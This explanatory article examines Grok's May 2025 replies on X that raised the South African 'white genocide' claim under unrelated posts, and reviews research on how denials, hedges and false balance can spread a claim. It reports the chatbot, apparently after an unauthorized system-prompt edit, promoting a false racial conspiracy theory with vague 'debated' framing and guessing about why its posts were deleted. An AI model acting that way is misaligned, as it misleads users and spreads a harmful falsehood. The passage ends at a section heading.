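# Grok's unprompted "white genocide" replies of May 2025: how a hedged mention can promote a claim

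## Grok on X, the "white genocide" claim, and what a hedged mention is

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, answered questions about baseball, pets and television with remarks on an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. The users had not brought up South Africa. Many of the replies called the claim contested or unproven.

These replies are harder to judge than one that stated the claim as fact. Much of their content was cautious and some of it was accurate, but they still showed a racial conspiracy theory to someone who wanted to know about a ballplayer's salary.

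### The @grok account

Most chatbots answer in a private window, but Grok also has a public account on X. In early March 2025, users found that they could tag @grok in a post and get a public answer in the same thread (heise online, *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*). *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 such exchanges from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes the incident. About 80% of the prompts were replies in an existing thread. The median prompt came about five hours after the thread started, and Grok's median response time was 2.68 minutes.

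The questions often depended on the posts above them. In the sample, 36.6% of prompts requested information and another 17.8% asked Grok to verify something, in words such as "Is this true?". A question like that gives almost no indication of its subject, so the model has to find one in the surrounding text. On the day of the incident, Gizmodo journalists asked Grok the same question under a comedy writer's photograph of a puppy. Grok's answer, reprinted in *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’*, was about South African farm murders.

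A typical Grok reply reaches few people. The median reply in the sample had 44 impressions and no likes, so Bobek and colleagues suppose that its main reader is the person who asked. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, studied the account from August to November 2025 and found even smaller audiences, with half the replies getting 20 views or fewer after two days. But it also counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August alone, and found that people who disagreed with each other called Grok in to decide who was right, which private chatbot logs seldom show. Some users were thus treating the account as a referee, so its stray remarks would get more attention than a bystander's.

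When somebody tags Grok, the model receives a single run of text. It starts with the system prompt, the operator's instructions that a model receives before the user's message, followed by posts from the thread and the question. The model then produces a reply that fits all of this text. The user doesn't see the system prompt in the thread, but the operator can use it to set a tone, forbid a subject or say how to treat a controversy. For instance, according to The Verge's article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI told Grok in its instructions that it was "extremely skeptical". The company, whose public code page is now named SpaceXAI, has published prompts for both the Grok chat assistant and the @grok account since the incident.

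The same system prompt goes out with every request, whatever the thread is about. An instruction on a particular controversy is therefore present even when nobody has raised it, and the model has to disregard the instruction when it does not apply. If the instruction is badly worded, or the model follows instructions too readily, the subject can appear in unrelated answers. Editing the prompt is also quick because it requires no retraining. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports two computer scientists' view that someone in a great hurry to change a bot's output, and careless of the side effects, would edit the system prompt. For these reasons, people suspected early on that the system prompt had caused Grok's "white genocide" replies.

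### The claim and the evidence on it

"White genocide" was a far-right slogan long before Musk took it up. It refers to the belief that somebody is deliberately exterminating white people around the world, and scholars trace its popularity to a 1988 manifesto by the American neo-Nazi David Lane. The South African version holds that murders on farms are the start of a campaign to wipe out white farmers, above all Afrikaners, the Afrikaans-speaking descendants of mainly Dutch settlers. (An older name for them, Boers, means "farmers".) Under the 1948 United Nations convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A count of victims therefore cannot settle the matter alone, but it can show whether the claim is plausible.

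The "white genocide" claim is false. According to figures The New York Times published, 225 people were killed on South African farms in the four years from April 2020 to March 2024. Of these, 101 were farm workers, who are mostly black. South Africa has roughly 26,000 murders a year, and about 56 of them, or around one in 460, are farm killings.

Farm attacks, which include robberies and assaults in which nobody dies, are several times as common as farm murders. In a reply that Gizmodo reprinted, Grok gave totals of 4,308 attacks and 806 murders between 2010 and August 2023. These figures come from a chatbot and have no source attached, so they may be unreliable, though 806 murders over that period is about 59 a year, close to the newspaper's rate. Police data and academic research point mainly to ordinary crime as the motive, and the victims belong to every race. The Institute for Security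 Studies, a research organisation in Pretoria, has called the idea of a white genocide in South Africa "completely false".

The danger to an individual farmer depends on how many people live and work on farms, so farm murders' share of all murders does not measure it. An isolated homestead may well be a frightening place to live, and the police could be neglecting farmers without any genocide taking place. The claim probably persists partly because it refers to deaths that did happen.

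A court addressed the claim three months before the incident, in a dispute over a will. Grantland Bray, a quadriplegic man who had for years expected an imminent slaughter of white people, left the balance of his estate to the Boerelegioen, a group that presents itself as a civil defence movement for whites. His siblings challenged the bequest. On 18 February 2025 the Western Cape High Court struck it down in *Gerntholtz and Others v Pieterse N.O and Others* (2025), because the will did not make clear which of several Boerelegioen entities should inherit and because the money would have paid for unlawful paramilitary training. In explaining the decision, Judge Allie called the white genocide that Bray feared "clearly imagined and not real". The judge also compared talk of farm murders as the first stage of the supposed genocide with the "swart gevaar" (black danger), the fear that the apartheid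 government had used to justify itself.

The BBC reported the case as *Claims of white genocide 'not real', South African court rules*, and the phrase has been widely repeated since. The headline is accurate, but the ruling is weaker evidence against the claim than it suggests. The Boerelegioen had filed written answers, but its attorney withdrew a few days before the hearing and nobody appeared to argue its side. The judge was deciding who should get a dead man's money and did not examine any crime statistics. The ruling shows that a South African court regards the claim as a fantasy, but the murder figures are better evidence of whether the claim is true.

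### "Kill the Boer"

People who press the claim often cite "Dubula ibhunu", a song from the struggle against apartheid whose title is usually translated as "Kill the Boer" or "Shoot the Boer". Julius Malema, leader of the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a left-wing opposition party, has sung it at rallies for years. His main opponent in court has been AfriForum, a civil rights organisation that emphasises minority rights.

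AfriForum won at first, when the Equality Court in Johannesburg held in September 2011, in *AfriForum and Another v Malema and Another* (2011), that the lyrics were hate speech and forbade the respondents to sing them at any public or private meeting. The two sides then settled, and the Supreme Court of Appeal made the settlement an order of court in November 2012. Malema kept singing the song, sometimes replacing "kill" with "kiss", and AfriForum complained again in December 2020.

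This time AfriForum lost at every level. Judge Edwin Molahlehi dismissed its complaint on 25 August 2022. He accepted that the chant was not to be taken literally and saw it as a protest about land and economic exclusion, as Broughton reported in *Judge rules that "Kill the boer - Kill the farmer" is not hate speech* (2022). AfriForum appealed, and the appeal judges found that a reasonably well-informed person would recognise an old struggle song that Malema was using provocatively to advance his party's politics, and would not hear a call to shoot farmers. The constitution protected the performance even if some people found it shocking, according to the Supreme Court of Appeal's *Media Summary of Judgment Delivered in the Supreme Court of Appeal* (2024). On 27 March 2025, the Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw no reasonable prospect of success, as Qodashe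 reported in *ConCourt dismisses AfriForum's application for leave to appeal 'Kill the boer' ruling* (2025).

AfriForum accused the Constitutional Court of having legalised calls for the murder of Afrikaners and farmers. It had argued on appeal that Malema was romanticising the violence of farm attacks. AfriForum's *Malema and the EFF guilty of hate speech* (2025) reports that the Equality Court in Cape Town ruled against him in August 2025 over statements at a party meeting in 2022, but that is a separate case and does not affect the rulings on the song. AfriForum's complaint is about incitement, and a court could accept all of it without establishing who is killing whom on South African farms, or why. Others go further. The Boerelegioen's manifesto refers to a "promised slaughter of whites", and Musk has accused South African politicians of openly pushing for genocide.

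### The week of 14 May

Musk was born in Pretoria and left South Africa at 17. He had been posting about the "white genocide" claim since at least July 2023, and on 24 March 2025 he complained that the established media never mention white genocide in South Africa. Shortly before the incident he shared a post about a road lined with white crosses. The crosses commemorated farmers of all races, but the post presented them as one for each murdered white farmer. His post had 43 million views by the time Gizmodo wrote about it. Musk was then an adviser to President Donald Trump, who in February had cut off aid to South Africa and offered Afrikaners refuge in the United States, while suspending refugee admissions for nearly everyone else. The first 59 white South Africans admitted under this programme landed outside Washington on Monday 12 May, two days before Grok's unprompted replies on 14 May.

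Many people asked Grok about South Africa on purpose. Under Musk's post about the crosses, the user with the top question tagged Grok and requested a fact check. Grok answered that the crosses stood for victims of all races and that farm murders were part of a much larger crime problem. Another user, who had asked in March about Musk's complaint against the media, asked again that same Wednesday to see whether anything had changed, and Grok replied that no credible evidence supported the claim. Those answers were broadly right. Grok's reply under the puppy post covered much of the same material, but nobody there had asked about South Africa.

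### Mentioning, hedging and implying

A hedged mention brings up a claim while marking it as disputed, uncertain or unsupported, as in "Some say the bridge is unsafe, but nobody has shown it." The hedge indicates how far the listener should believe the claim. Mentioning the claim still makes it a topic, however strong the hedge is, because a speaker cannot call something unproven without naming it.

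Salience is how prominent a subject is in someone's attention. It can rise while their belief in a claim about the subject stays the same or falls. A person who reads ten articles debunking a rumour may end up quite sure it is false and still think about it every day.

A hedged mention also has an effect beyond drawing attention, which the philosopher Paul Grice's concept of implicature helps describe. Implicature is what a listener infers from the fact that a speaker said something, beyond the literal content of the words. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice argued that people in a conversation normally assume each other to be cooperating, which for him meant following certain maxims. These include quality, which means speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for; quantity, which means they should give as much information as the occasion calls for; and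 relation, which means they should be relevant.

In Grice's own example, a driver is standing beside a car that has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say whether the garage is open or has petrol to sell. The driver infers both, because the remark would otherwise be no use to him and he assumes the passer-by meant to help. A listener assumes that a remark is relevant and works out what would have to be true, or what the speaker would have to think, for it to be relevant.

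Suppose a patient with a sore knee asks a doctor why it hurts on the stairs, and the doctor replies, "There is a rumour that the water in this clinic is contaminated. It is unproven." Suppose also that both sentences are true.

The patient knows that the doctor heard the question. He also assumes that what a doctor says in a consulting room bears on the complaint, or at least on the patient's health. The remark about the water has nothing to do with knees. It would make sense if the doctor thought the patient should keep the water in mind, and the doctor must realise that the patient will take it this way but has done nothing to prevent it. The patient concludes that the doctor thinks the water matters, here and to him. The doctor never said so, and if the patient complained afterwards, the doctor could truthfully reply that he had only called the rumour unproven.

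The patient still reasons this way when the doctor calls the rumour "unproven". That word satisfies the maxim of quality, since the doctor has claimed nothing without evidence. But the patient starts wondering because of the maxim of relation, and a hedge does not make the rumour relevant. If anything, it makes the remark more puzzling, because a rumour with no evidence is an even odder thing to bring up during an appointment about a knee. The patient then has to suppose that the doctor had a weightier reason for mentioning it.

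The patient draws the inference because he hadn't asked about the water. If he had pointed at the tap and asked, "Is that safe to drink?", the same two sentences would have been a plain answer, perhaps a slightly unhelpful one, and he would have had no reason to wonder why the doctor was talking about water. The doctor can also cancel the implicature by giving another reason for the remark, such as "I only mention it because the notice on the door worries people." Grice regarded it as a general feature of conversational implicatures that a speaker can withdraw them without contradicting anything already said.

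The choice of hedge also matters, because of the maxim of quantity. "Unproven" is weaker than "false". If the laboratory had tested the water last week and found it clean, a cooperative doctor would mention it, so a patient who hears only "unproven" will tend to assume that no such result exists. The reply under the puppy photo called the genocide claim "highly contested" and ended by saying the truth was unclear. A reader who didn't know the murder figures would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the evidence was unclear.

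Grice's theory can apply to a chatbot's replies even though he based it on what speakers intend, and it is doubtful that Grok intended anything in his sense. The listener draws the inference, and to do so needs only to treat the reply as a contribution to the conversation. People who ask Grok to settle their arguments are plainly doing that. Since 1981, psychologists have run experiments with denied and doubted claims to study how readily people draw such inferences and whether a hedged mention shifts belief as well as attention.

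A more serious difficulty is that this reasoning depends on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. If the doctor had answered every question that morning with the rumour about the water, the patients would have compared notes and begun to suspect that something was wrong with the doctor. Many X users began to suspect the same of Grok on 14 May, once they had seen a few of its replies side by side. Someone who saw only one reply, under a post about something else, had less reason to suspect a problem.

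## 1981 to 2023: experiments on denied, doubted and repeated claims

The patient who puzzles over the clinic's water is hypothetical, and real listeners may not reason so carefully. Since 1981 psychologists have shown people headlines, news reports and trivia in which somebody denies or doubts a claim, and then measured what those people thought. The early results were alarming because a denial seemed to have some of the same effect as an accusation. By the early 2010s researchers were advising fact-checkers not to repeat a myth when correcting it. Later experiments did not find most of the harm expected from plain corrections, but the findings on weaker hedges are less reassuring.

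### Headlines that accuse by asking or denying

Daniel Wegner and three colleagues published *Incrimination through innuendo* in 1981. Participants read newspaper headlines about people they had never heard of, then gave their impressions of them. A headline might assert that a man had links with the Mafia, ask whether he did, or deny it. For comparison, other headlines reported something neutral, such as the man's arrival in the city.

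Headlines that asserted an accusation left the worst impressions of the person named, but headlines that posed it as a question did nearly as much harm. Even denials left readers with a somewhat lower opinion of the person than neutral headlines did. The innuendo effect is this tendency of a question or denial that mentions an accusation to worsen people's impression of whoever it names.

A reader's impression of a man can differ from what the reader believes about him. Someone could be fairly sure that he has nothing to do with the Mafia and still feel that he must keep odd company. The participants also read only a single line, so almost anything in it would have strongly affected their impressions. Later experiments have given conflicting results on whether a retracted accusation keeps hurting someone's image.

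A year later Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, suggested an explanation for why questions incriminate. People know that, by the rules of conversation, a speaker needs some grounds for what he asks. Listeners who hear a leading question therefore infer that the questioner had evidence, and they treat the question itself as weak evidence. A cooperative answer can strengthen that impression. If an interviewer asks a woman what she does to liven up a dull party, the audience assumes he has heard that she is outgoing, and her polite answer about party games then seems to confirm it.

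Denials need a slightly different explanation, because readers are told outright that the accusation is untrue. Gruenfeld and Wyer (1992), in *Semantics and pragmatics of social influence*, traced the effect to the reader's assumption that a statement must be informative. If a newspaper prints "The mayor is not a foreign spy," readers who never supposed that he was learn nothing from the sentence at face value. Newspapers do not normally print things that everybody already accepts, so the readers look for something that would make it news. The obvious candidate is that somebody has reason to suspect the mayor, and the readers go from almost no belief that he is a spy to a little. Grice's maxim of relation predicts similar reasoning when a remark seems to have no point.

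In the experiments, participants read affirmations or denials of propositions, supposedly from newspapers or reference volumes. When people already assumed that a proposition was false, a denial increased their belief in it. It also increased their belief in related propositions that would support the first if true. Gruenfeld and Wyer called this a boomerang effect. For denials attributed to newspapers, it was nearly as large as the direct effect of affirming the proposition.

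The boomerang effect also occurred in reverse. When a source affirmed something that people already took to be true, they believed it less. For example, if a newspaper reports that the mayor was sober at Tuesday's meeting, readers will wonder whether the mayor was drunk at other meetings. This result is good evidence for the informativeness account, because if denials raised belief merely by making a claim more familiar, affirming a true claim should raise belief in it too.

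The effect of the denials disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked participants to consider what the statements implied. This suggests that the boomerang effect depends on fairly casual reading. A reader who considers what the newspaper has said about the mayor can see that it has given no evidence against him.

*Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks! Or Was She?* describes a later experiment that applied the idea to conspiracy theories. Participants rated the plausibility of 24 newspaper statements, eight of them about conspiracy theories. They rated each statement first without a source and then with a newspaper named as the source, either a serious paper or a free one of lower standing. How informative the statements were affected the ratings, in line with the 1992 account. Participants nevertheless found the official versions of events more plausible than the conspiracy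 versions.

Comparing a person's ratings before and after a message can mislead researchers. Ratings contain some random error, so a statement rated extremely low the first time will tend to be rated slightly higher the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It looks just like a boomerang effect, since a claim that people find nearly impossible has little room to move except upwards. Researchers can account for it with a comparison group that never sees the message, and much of the dispute over corrections has been about whether they had one.

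### Repetition and the "disputed" label

A separate line of research concerns repetition rather than what readers infer about a speaker. People tend to judge a repeated statement truer than a new one, even when nobody argues for it or vouches for it. Mikell and Powell, in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, cite a 1977 paper by Hasher and colleagues for this "illusory truth effect", and many others have found it since. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to take in, and readers mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign that the sentence is true. Familiarity may also suggest that many other people accept the claim.

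Reading a false claim once can slightly increase belief in it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, had some participants read obscure false claims once, without any comment on their truth. A week later, these participants rated the claims 5.06 on average, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), compared with 4.29 among people who had never seen them. Participants who rated the claims right after reading them showed no such gain, and in another of the experiments the gain for false claims was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that a single exposure has a small effect and that whether a given experiment detects it is partly a matter of chance.

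A mention that contains no claim may still make a later claim slightly easier to believe, because it brings the subject to mind. Zhang and Schwarz refer to earlier findings that mere exposure to a topic, such as "A hen's body temperature", can make people more willing to accept a specific statement about it later.

Mikell and Powell reasonably ask whether a higher truth rating amounts to belief, since a real belief does more than produce a number on a scale. The 2020 experiments partly answer this because they also used indirect questions, in which participants rated their agreement with statements that did not repeat the claim but that a believer would tend to accept. After a week, people who had read the false claims once scored 5.51 on these questions, against 5.01 for people who had not. So the exposure had affected their reasoning a little, as well as their ratings.

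Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019), in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*, tested whether short qualifiers cancel the effect. Participants studied statements that came with words such as "certain", "improbable" or "impossible". Two days later they rated the truth of those statements and some new ones, mixed together, and gave higher ratings to the statements they had seen before. In three of the four main studies every qualifier cast doubt on its statement, and participants still rated the statements they had seen, including those described as impossible, as truer than the new ones.

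Three more studies by Stanley and colleagues suggested that the effect did not depend on whether participants remembered the qualifiers. Statements were easier to read when participants had seen them before, and this ease drove the truth judgements despite the qualifiers.

In a study published in 2018, Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand showed people false news headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Some carried the notice Facebook then used to mark stories disputed by third-party fact-checkers. Participants later rated headlines they had already seen as more accurate than new ones, even when the headlines had carried the notice. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the word "disputed". The effect of repetition was again small, and most people still rated the false headlines as inaccurate.

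Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2019) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that attaching warnings to some false headlines makes people think the headlines without warnings are more accurate than they otherwise would. Readers seem to assume that a checker has looked at the unlabelled headlines and passed them.

### Whether a correction can spread a claim

If repetition makes claims seem truer, a correction can weaken its own effect, because it generally has to repeat the claim it corrects. In the worst case, called familiarity backfire, this repetition causes the correction to raise belief in the false claim. For some years, many researchers were concerned enough about this to recommend that educators and journalists mention myths as little as possible.

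The evidence for this advice was thin. According to Ecker and colleagues, the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. Those researchers gave people a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, the readers misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts, and their attitudes to the vaccine were more negative than those of people who had not seen the flyer. But when Cameron and colleagues later compared several ways of correcting flu-vaccine myths, including that flyer, the myths-and-facts format worked best and the facts-only version did worst. Repeating the myth may help because readers then have it and its correction in mind together, and can notice that they conflict.

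That still left people who had never heard the myth. A claim gains most of its familiarity the first time someone encounters it, so a denial shown to people who don't know the claim, called a standalone correction, has the most potential to backfire. It could also give the claim some credibility by implying that someone believes it. Standalone corrections are therefore the hardest test for people who issue corrections. An X user who first hears of a conspiracy theory from a chatbot that calls it unproven is in the same situation as someone shown a standalone correction.

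In a 2020 paper, Ecker and colleagues tested whether repeating a false claim in a correction can do harm by making the claim more familiar. One of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky, had helped write some of the earlier advice against repeating myths. They had 91 people rate 48 claims for familiarity and believability, then picked twelve that hardly anyone knew, six true and six false. One of the true claims was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. The corrections looked like social-media posts from a fictional fact-checking group called Facts First. Each repeated the false claim and added the word "FALSE" and a red cross, but gave no reasons. Reasons help people remember a correction, so the researchers left them out to make any harm from familiarity as likely as possible to appear.

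In each of the three experiments, one group saw neither claims nor corrections. Other participants saw only the corrections, and most of them took the test a week later, when memory for a correction has faded but the claim still feels familiar. In the third experiment, participants also had to remember a pattern of dots while they read each correction, and the pattern was either trivial or hard. The table gives the average scores for the false claims. Both scales run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more belief.

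| Experiment and group | Indirect questions | Direct belief rating |
|---|---|---|
| First (371 people): saw nothing | 5.06 | 4.38 |
| First: correction only, a week later | 5.40 | 4.39 |
| Second (939 people): saw nothing | 5.01 | 4.29 |
| Second: correction only, same day | 3.65 | 2.37 |
| Second: correction only, a week later | 4.99 | 3.99 |
| Third (408 people): saw nothing | 5.11 | 4.52 |
| Third: correction only, easy dots, a week later | 4.74 | 4.02 |
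| Third: correction only, hard dots, a week later | 5.08 | 4.16 |

The first experiment found a backfire. People who had seen only the corrections scored about a third of a point higher on the indirect questions than people who had seen nothing, though their direct ratings were nearly identical. The second experiment repeated the comparison with more people per group, and the difference disappeared. In the third, with the easy dot patterns, the correction lowered belief on both measures after a week. With the hard patterns, most of this benefit was lost, but the correction still did not backfire.

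The table shows how quickly the effect of a bare "FALSE" fades. Immediately after reading, the correction had lowered the direct rating to 2.37, almost two points below the group that saw nothing. A week later, most of that difference had disappeared. Fact-checks that confirmed true claims lasted much better, with direct ratings of 5.56 on the same day and 5.71 a week later. This makes sense if memory for a fact-check fades faster than familiarity with the claim. Both raise belief in a true claim, so it hardly matters which lasts longer, but familiarity also raises belief in a false claim, and this offsets more of the correction's effect as memory of the correction fades.

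Autry and Duarte (2021), in *Correcting the unknown*, reported the opposite result. Their participants read passages that either did or did not mention a detail, such as a blue car. They then read a correction ("not blue"), a replacement ("red") or neither, and answered open-ended questions. The correction reduced how often people mentioned the blue car in their answers if they had already read about it, but increased mentions among people who had not.

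Autry and Duarte argued that earlier researchers had missed this because they had tested licensed negations, where the reader can easily see what is being denied and why. "FALSE" under a complete statement is licensed because the reader can see the statement it denies. A denial of something everybody half expects, such as a common stereotype, is also licensed. "The car was not blue" is unlicensed if nobody had suggested that it was. The reader has to work out why anyone would say so, and the extra work may fix the blue car in memory.

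This idea is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The first experiment used a single passage. The second used six, and Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* that the increase among people who hadn't encountered the detail was no longer statistically significant there. The researchers may also have been counting something closer to salience than to belief, since someone who writes about a blue car has the blue car on their mind.

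Prike and colleagues then ran three experiments on a total of 1,156 people. They wrote short news reports about fictional events, each denying a possible cause that the report had not previously mentioned. In one, a Japanese football club leaves its star winger out of an important match, and the chairman says this is not because of a failed drug test. Other readers saw the same report with a harmless sentence in place of the denial, so they read nothing about a drug test.

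In the first experiment, 276 people answered open-ended questions, such as what would make a good headline for the report. An answer got a full point if it implied that the player had failed a drug test, half a point if it said so with some doubt, and nothing if it mentioned the drug test only to reject it. People who read the denial did not score significantly higher than people who read no denial.

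For the second experiment, the researchers switched to rating scales, which can detect smaller differences, and tested 604 people either immediately or after a week. Among those tested immediately, people who had read only the one-sentence denial relied on the false cause less than people who had read nothing about it, by about half a standard deviation. Among those tested after a week, the two groups did not differ. The researchers calculated that their data were about twelve times as likely if the denial had no effect after a week as if it had one.

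The third experiment compared the two denials that people in a pilot study had doubted most with the two they had doubted least. In one of the most doubted, a city spokesperson said that the costs of building a stadium had not caused the city's budget deficit. On the rating scales, the less doubted denials again lowered belief, while the more doubted ones made no difference. In the open-ended answers, however, the more doubted denials backfired. One participant reasoned that since the city said the deficit was not due to the sports arena, "it is probably due to the sports arena".

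This evidence is hard to weigh. Nearly everyone who has read nothing about a stadium scores zero on an open-ended question, so any mention of stadiums can only raise scores, and Prike and colleagues warn that the measure may therefore produce false alarms. The suspicious and unsuspicious denials also came from different stories, so some other difference between the stories could explain the result. But the participant's reasoning is sensible, and it doesn't depend on familiarity. People who think a speaker is covering something up should take his denial as a hint.

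Other recent work mostly supports the view that familiarity backfire is rare. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to reproduce a 2017 result in which corrections of vaccine myths had seemed to backfire. According to a review cited in *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory*, such effects are not robust and often come from unreliable measures, or from before-and-after designs without a control group, which are vulnerable to regression to the mean. Kemp and colleagues (2024) still warn that reminders can sometimes backfire by making false news more familiar, but they cite Autry and Duarte for this, so the warning adds no new evidence.

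This evidence leaves open the important question of whether an unprompted denial backfires. Prike and colleagues suspected that Autry and Duarte's denials had seemed odd to readers. One passage, for example, said that a table turned out not to be square when nobody had mentioned a table. A reader who meets such an irrelevant denial may well assume there is some unstated reason to believe the thing denied, which is the explanation Gruenfeld and Wyer gave in 1992. Prike and colleagues therefore tested their own reports on a separate group beforehand and kept those in which the denial seemed least odd. That was the right way to isolate familiarity, but it means their reassuring results apply to denials that fit the story. They did not vary the oddness, and they say they can't be sure it explains the difference between the two papers.

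### Presenting two sides

Many hedged mentions only report that some people hold one view and some hold another, without denying either. This can accurately describe a real dispute. False balance is presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one.

In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler told participants how many members of a panel of experts took each side of various issues. On some issues nearly all the experts agreed, and on others they were split. In one condition participants got only the full counts, and in the other they also read comments from two experts, one for each side.

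The participants had the full count of expert opinion in front of them, so the pair of comments told them nothing new about the state of that opinion. Yet people who read the comments were worse at telling issues with strong agreement from issues without it. They also saw less agreement among the experts in general, and on issues where nearly all the experts agreed, they were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. A reader of an ordinary news story, who usually gets the two comments and no count, is presumably worse off.

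Koehler measured what people thought about the experts, and a person can believe that experts are divided without accepting the minority view. Some work on conspiracy theories suggests that the step from there to believing the claim is not large. The University of Exeter's press release *Innuendo alone can fuel conspiracy theories, research shows* (2018) describes a study in which news coverage that only implied coincidences and connections led people to believe false information. It lists quoting people who question the motives of institutions and corporations as one way journalists can unintentionally spread a conspiracy theory. The study did not test false balance, because the coverage hinted at a conspiracy without setting out two sides, but balanced reports also routinely quote doubters.

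A claim that readers have pieced together from hints is also hard to dislodge. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (Rich and Zaragoza, 2016) compared news stories that stated a false cause of an event with stories that only implied it. A later correction helped in both cases, but it was much less effective when the story had only implied the cause, even when the correction included an alternative explanation. Readers of the implied version did not disbelieve the correction any more than readers of the stated version, so disbelief does not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that people hold on more firmly to conclusions they have drawn themselves.

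### Three forms of hedge

A writer can mention a claim without endorsing it by saying "this is false, and here is why", "some say this, others say that" or "this is debated". Researchers have tested these approaches with different materials and comparison groups, so the results are hard to compare.

A flat denial with reasons works best. Even the bare "FALSE" tags and one-sentence denials in the recent experiments usually reduced belief at first and did no harm after a week. Reasons should make a denial more durable because they help people remember it. Explaining what is true instead helps even more. Nyhan and Reifler had a sample of Americans read short news dispatches about a fictional Alaskan state senator that contained innuendo about political misconduct. Giving readers another explanation for the events worked better than a denial, even when strong evidence backed the denial. The main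 dangers are that the audience distrusts the speaker, or that the denial is so out of place that people look for a motive. There is real but patchy evidence for both.

Treating both sides of a question evenly misleads people about how settled it is. Koehler's experiments are persuasive evidence of this because his participants had all the information they needed to avoid the mistake and made it anyway. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether an even-handed mention does more harm than silence, since every participant knew about the issue and had seen how many experts took each side.

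The evidence of harm is strongest for the bare hedge. Stanley and colleagues compared doubted statements with statements people had not seen, which is the comparison needed to judge a mention that could have been left out. They repeatedly found the same rise in truth ratings, even with words much stronger than "debated". If calling a statement "impossible" does not protect readers two days later, calling it "debated" is unlikely to. The 2018 experiments with Facebook's notice suggest the same about the word "disputed".

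This seems at odds with the finding that a "FALSE" tag does not raise belief after a week. Differences in the materials and delays may explain some of the contrast. But a fact-checker's red cross is entirely about whether the claim is true, while "improbable" is one word in a sentence about something else. Prike and colleagues suggest that a correction protects people partly by getting them to think about accuracy, and they cite experiments in which a prompt to do so prevented the illusory truth effect. Similarly, the boomerang effect that Gruenfeld and Wyer reported in 1992 disappeared once participants considered what the denials implied. A bare "this is debated" gives readers very little to consider because it omits who disputes the claim, on what evidence, and which side is right.

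## 14 May 2025: what Grok's replies said

The video of roadside crosses that Musk shared had appeared on X on Tuesday 13 May, the day before the incident. (The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*, an index of 22 press reports, includes the opening of a later New York Times article about it.) Grok's fact check under his post handled the subject fairly well, identifying the site as the Witkruis Monument and rejecting the caption's claim that every cross stood for a white farmer. The rest of the answer, as Gizmodo reprinted it, was vaguer, calling racial motives "debated" and claims that white South Africans face persecution "complex". Still, a user had asked about the crosses, and the whole answer was related to them.

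### From the first odd replies to the deletions

xAI later said that somebody changed the @grok account's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the time in an update. Users spotted the strange answers that afternoon, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW.

Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Unhinged Grok AI Is Rambling About “White Genocide”* that Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at The New York Times, drew attention to Grok's replies in a thread on X, and that Gizmodo published the first article about them. Other outlets followed within hours. Passionfruit, which covers internet culture, reported that Wednesday that Grok had posted dozens of such replies in the past hour.

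Some journalists tested Grok themselves. When Gizmodo asked its question under the puppy photo, Grok gave the South Africa reply, but when it asked the same question under a famous joke post about spending $3,600 on candles, Grok sensibly explained the joke. Grok also gave a normal answer to a question about a Time magazine article. CNBC reproduced the behaviour from several accounts, but the one prompt it quotes asked whether someone had programmed Grok to discuss "white genocide". That prompt mentioned the subject, so it can't show that Grok would have raised it unasked.

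The replies may have begun before Wednesday. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025), published that day, mentions screenshots from "the past few days" that its reporters could not immediately verify. The Daily Beast wrote that Grok had been doing this "since at least yesterday". However, the replies that journalists themselves dated are from Wednesday, and the two reports may just be loosely worded.

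Grok had stopped posting these replies by Wednesday afternoon, and most of them were gone, according to The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025). Ars Technica's journalists saw many disappear just before publishing their article, so they linked to archived copies instead. At 6:45 p.m. Eastern time, Gizmodo added a note that the puppy reply in its article had vanished too. According to most accounts, the episode lasted "a few" or "several" hours, but Gizmodo's note came about twelve hours after the time xAI gave for the change. Grok may well have been posting these replies all morning before any journalist saw one.

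Quartz reported that nearly all the replies were gone by Thursday morning. Grok no longer mentioned South Africa unless somebody asked about it, and in at least one new reply it called its earlier behaviour "a mistake".

Reports differ on who removed the posts. Gizmodo named X and Quartz named xAI, but these accounts hardly conflict because xAI had bought X in March. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that Grok itself deleted them after a backlash, though it is more likely that someone at the company did. When a user asked about the deletions, Grok answered that the reason was unclear and that X's moderation policies "likely play a role". This sounds like a guess, and nothing suggests that Grok had any information about the deletions.

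Deleting the replies kept new readers from finding them, but people who had already read one would not learn from the deletion that it was misleading.

### What people asked and what they got

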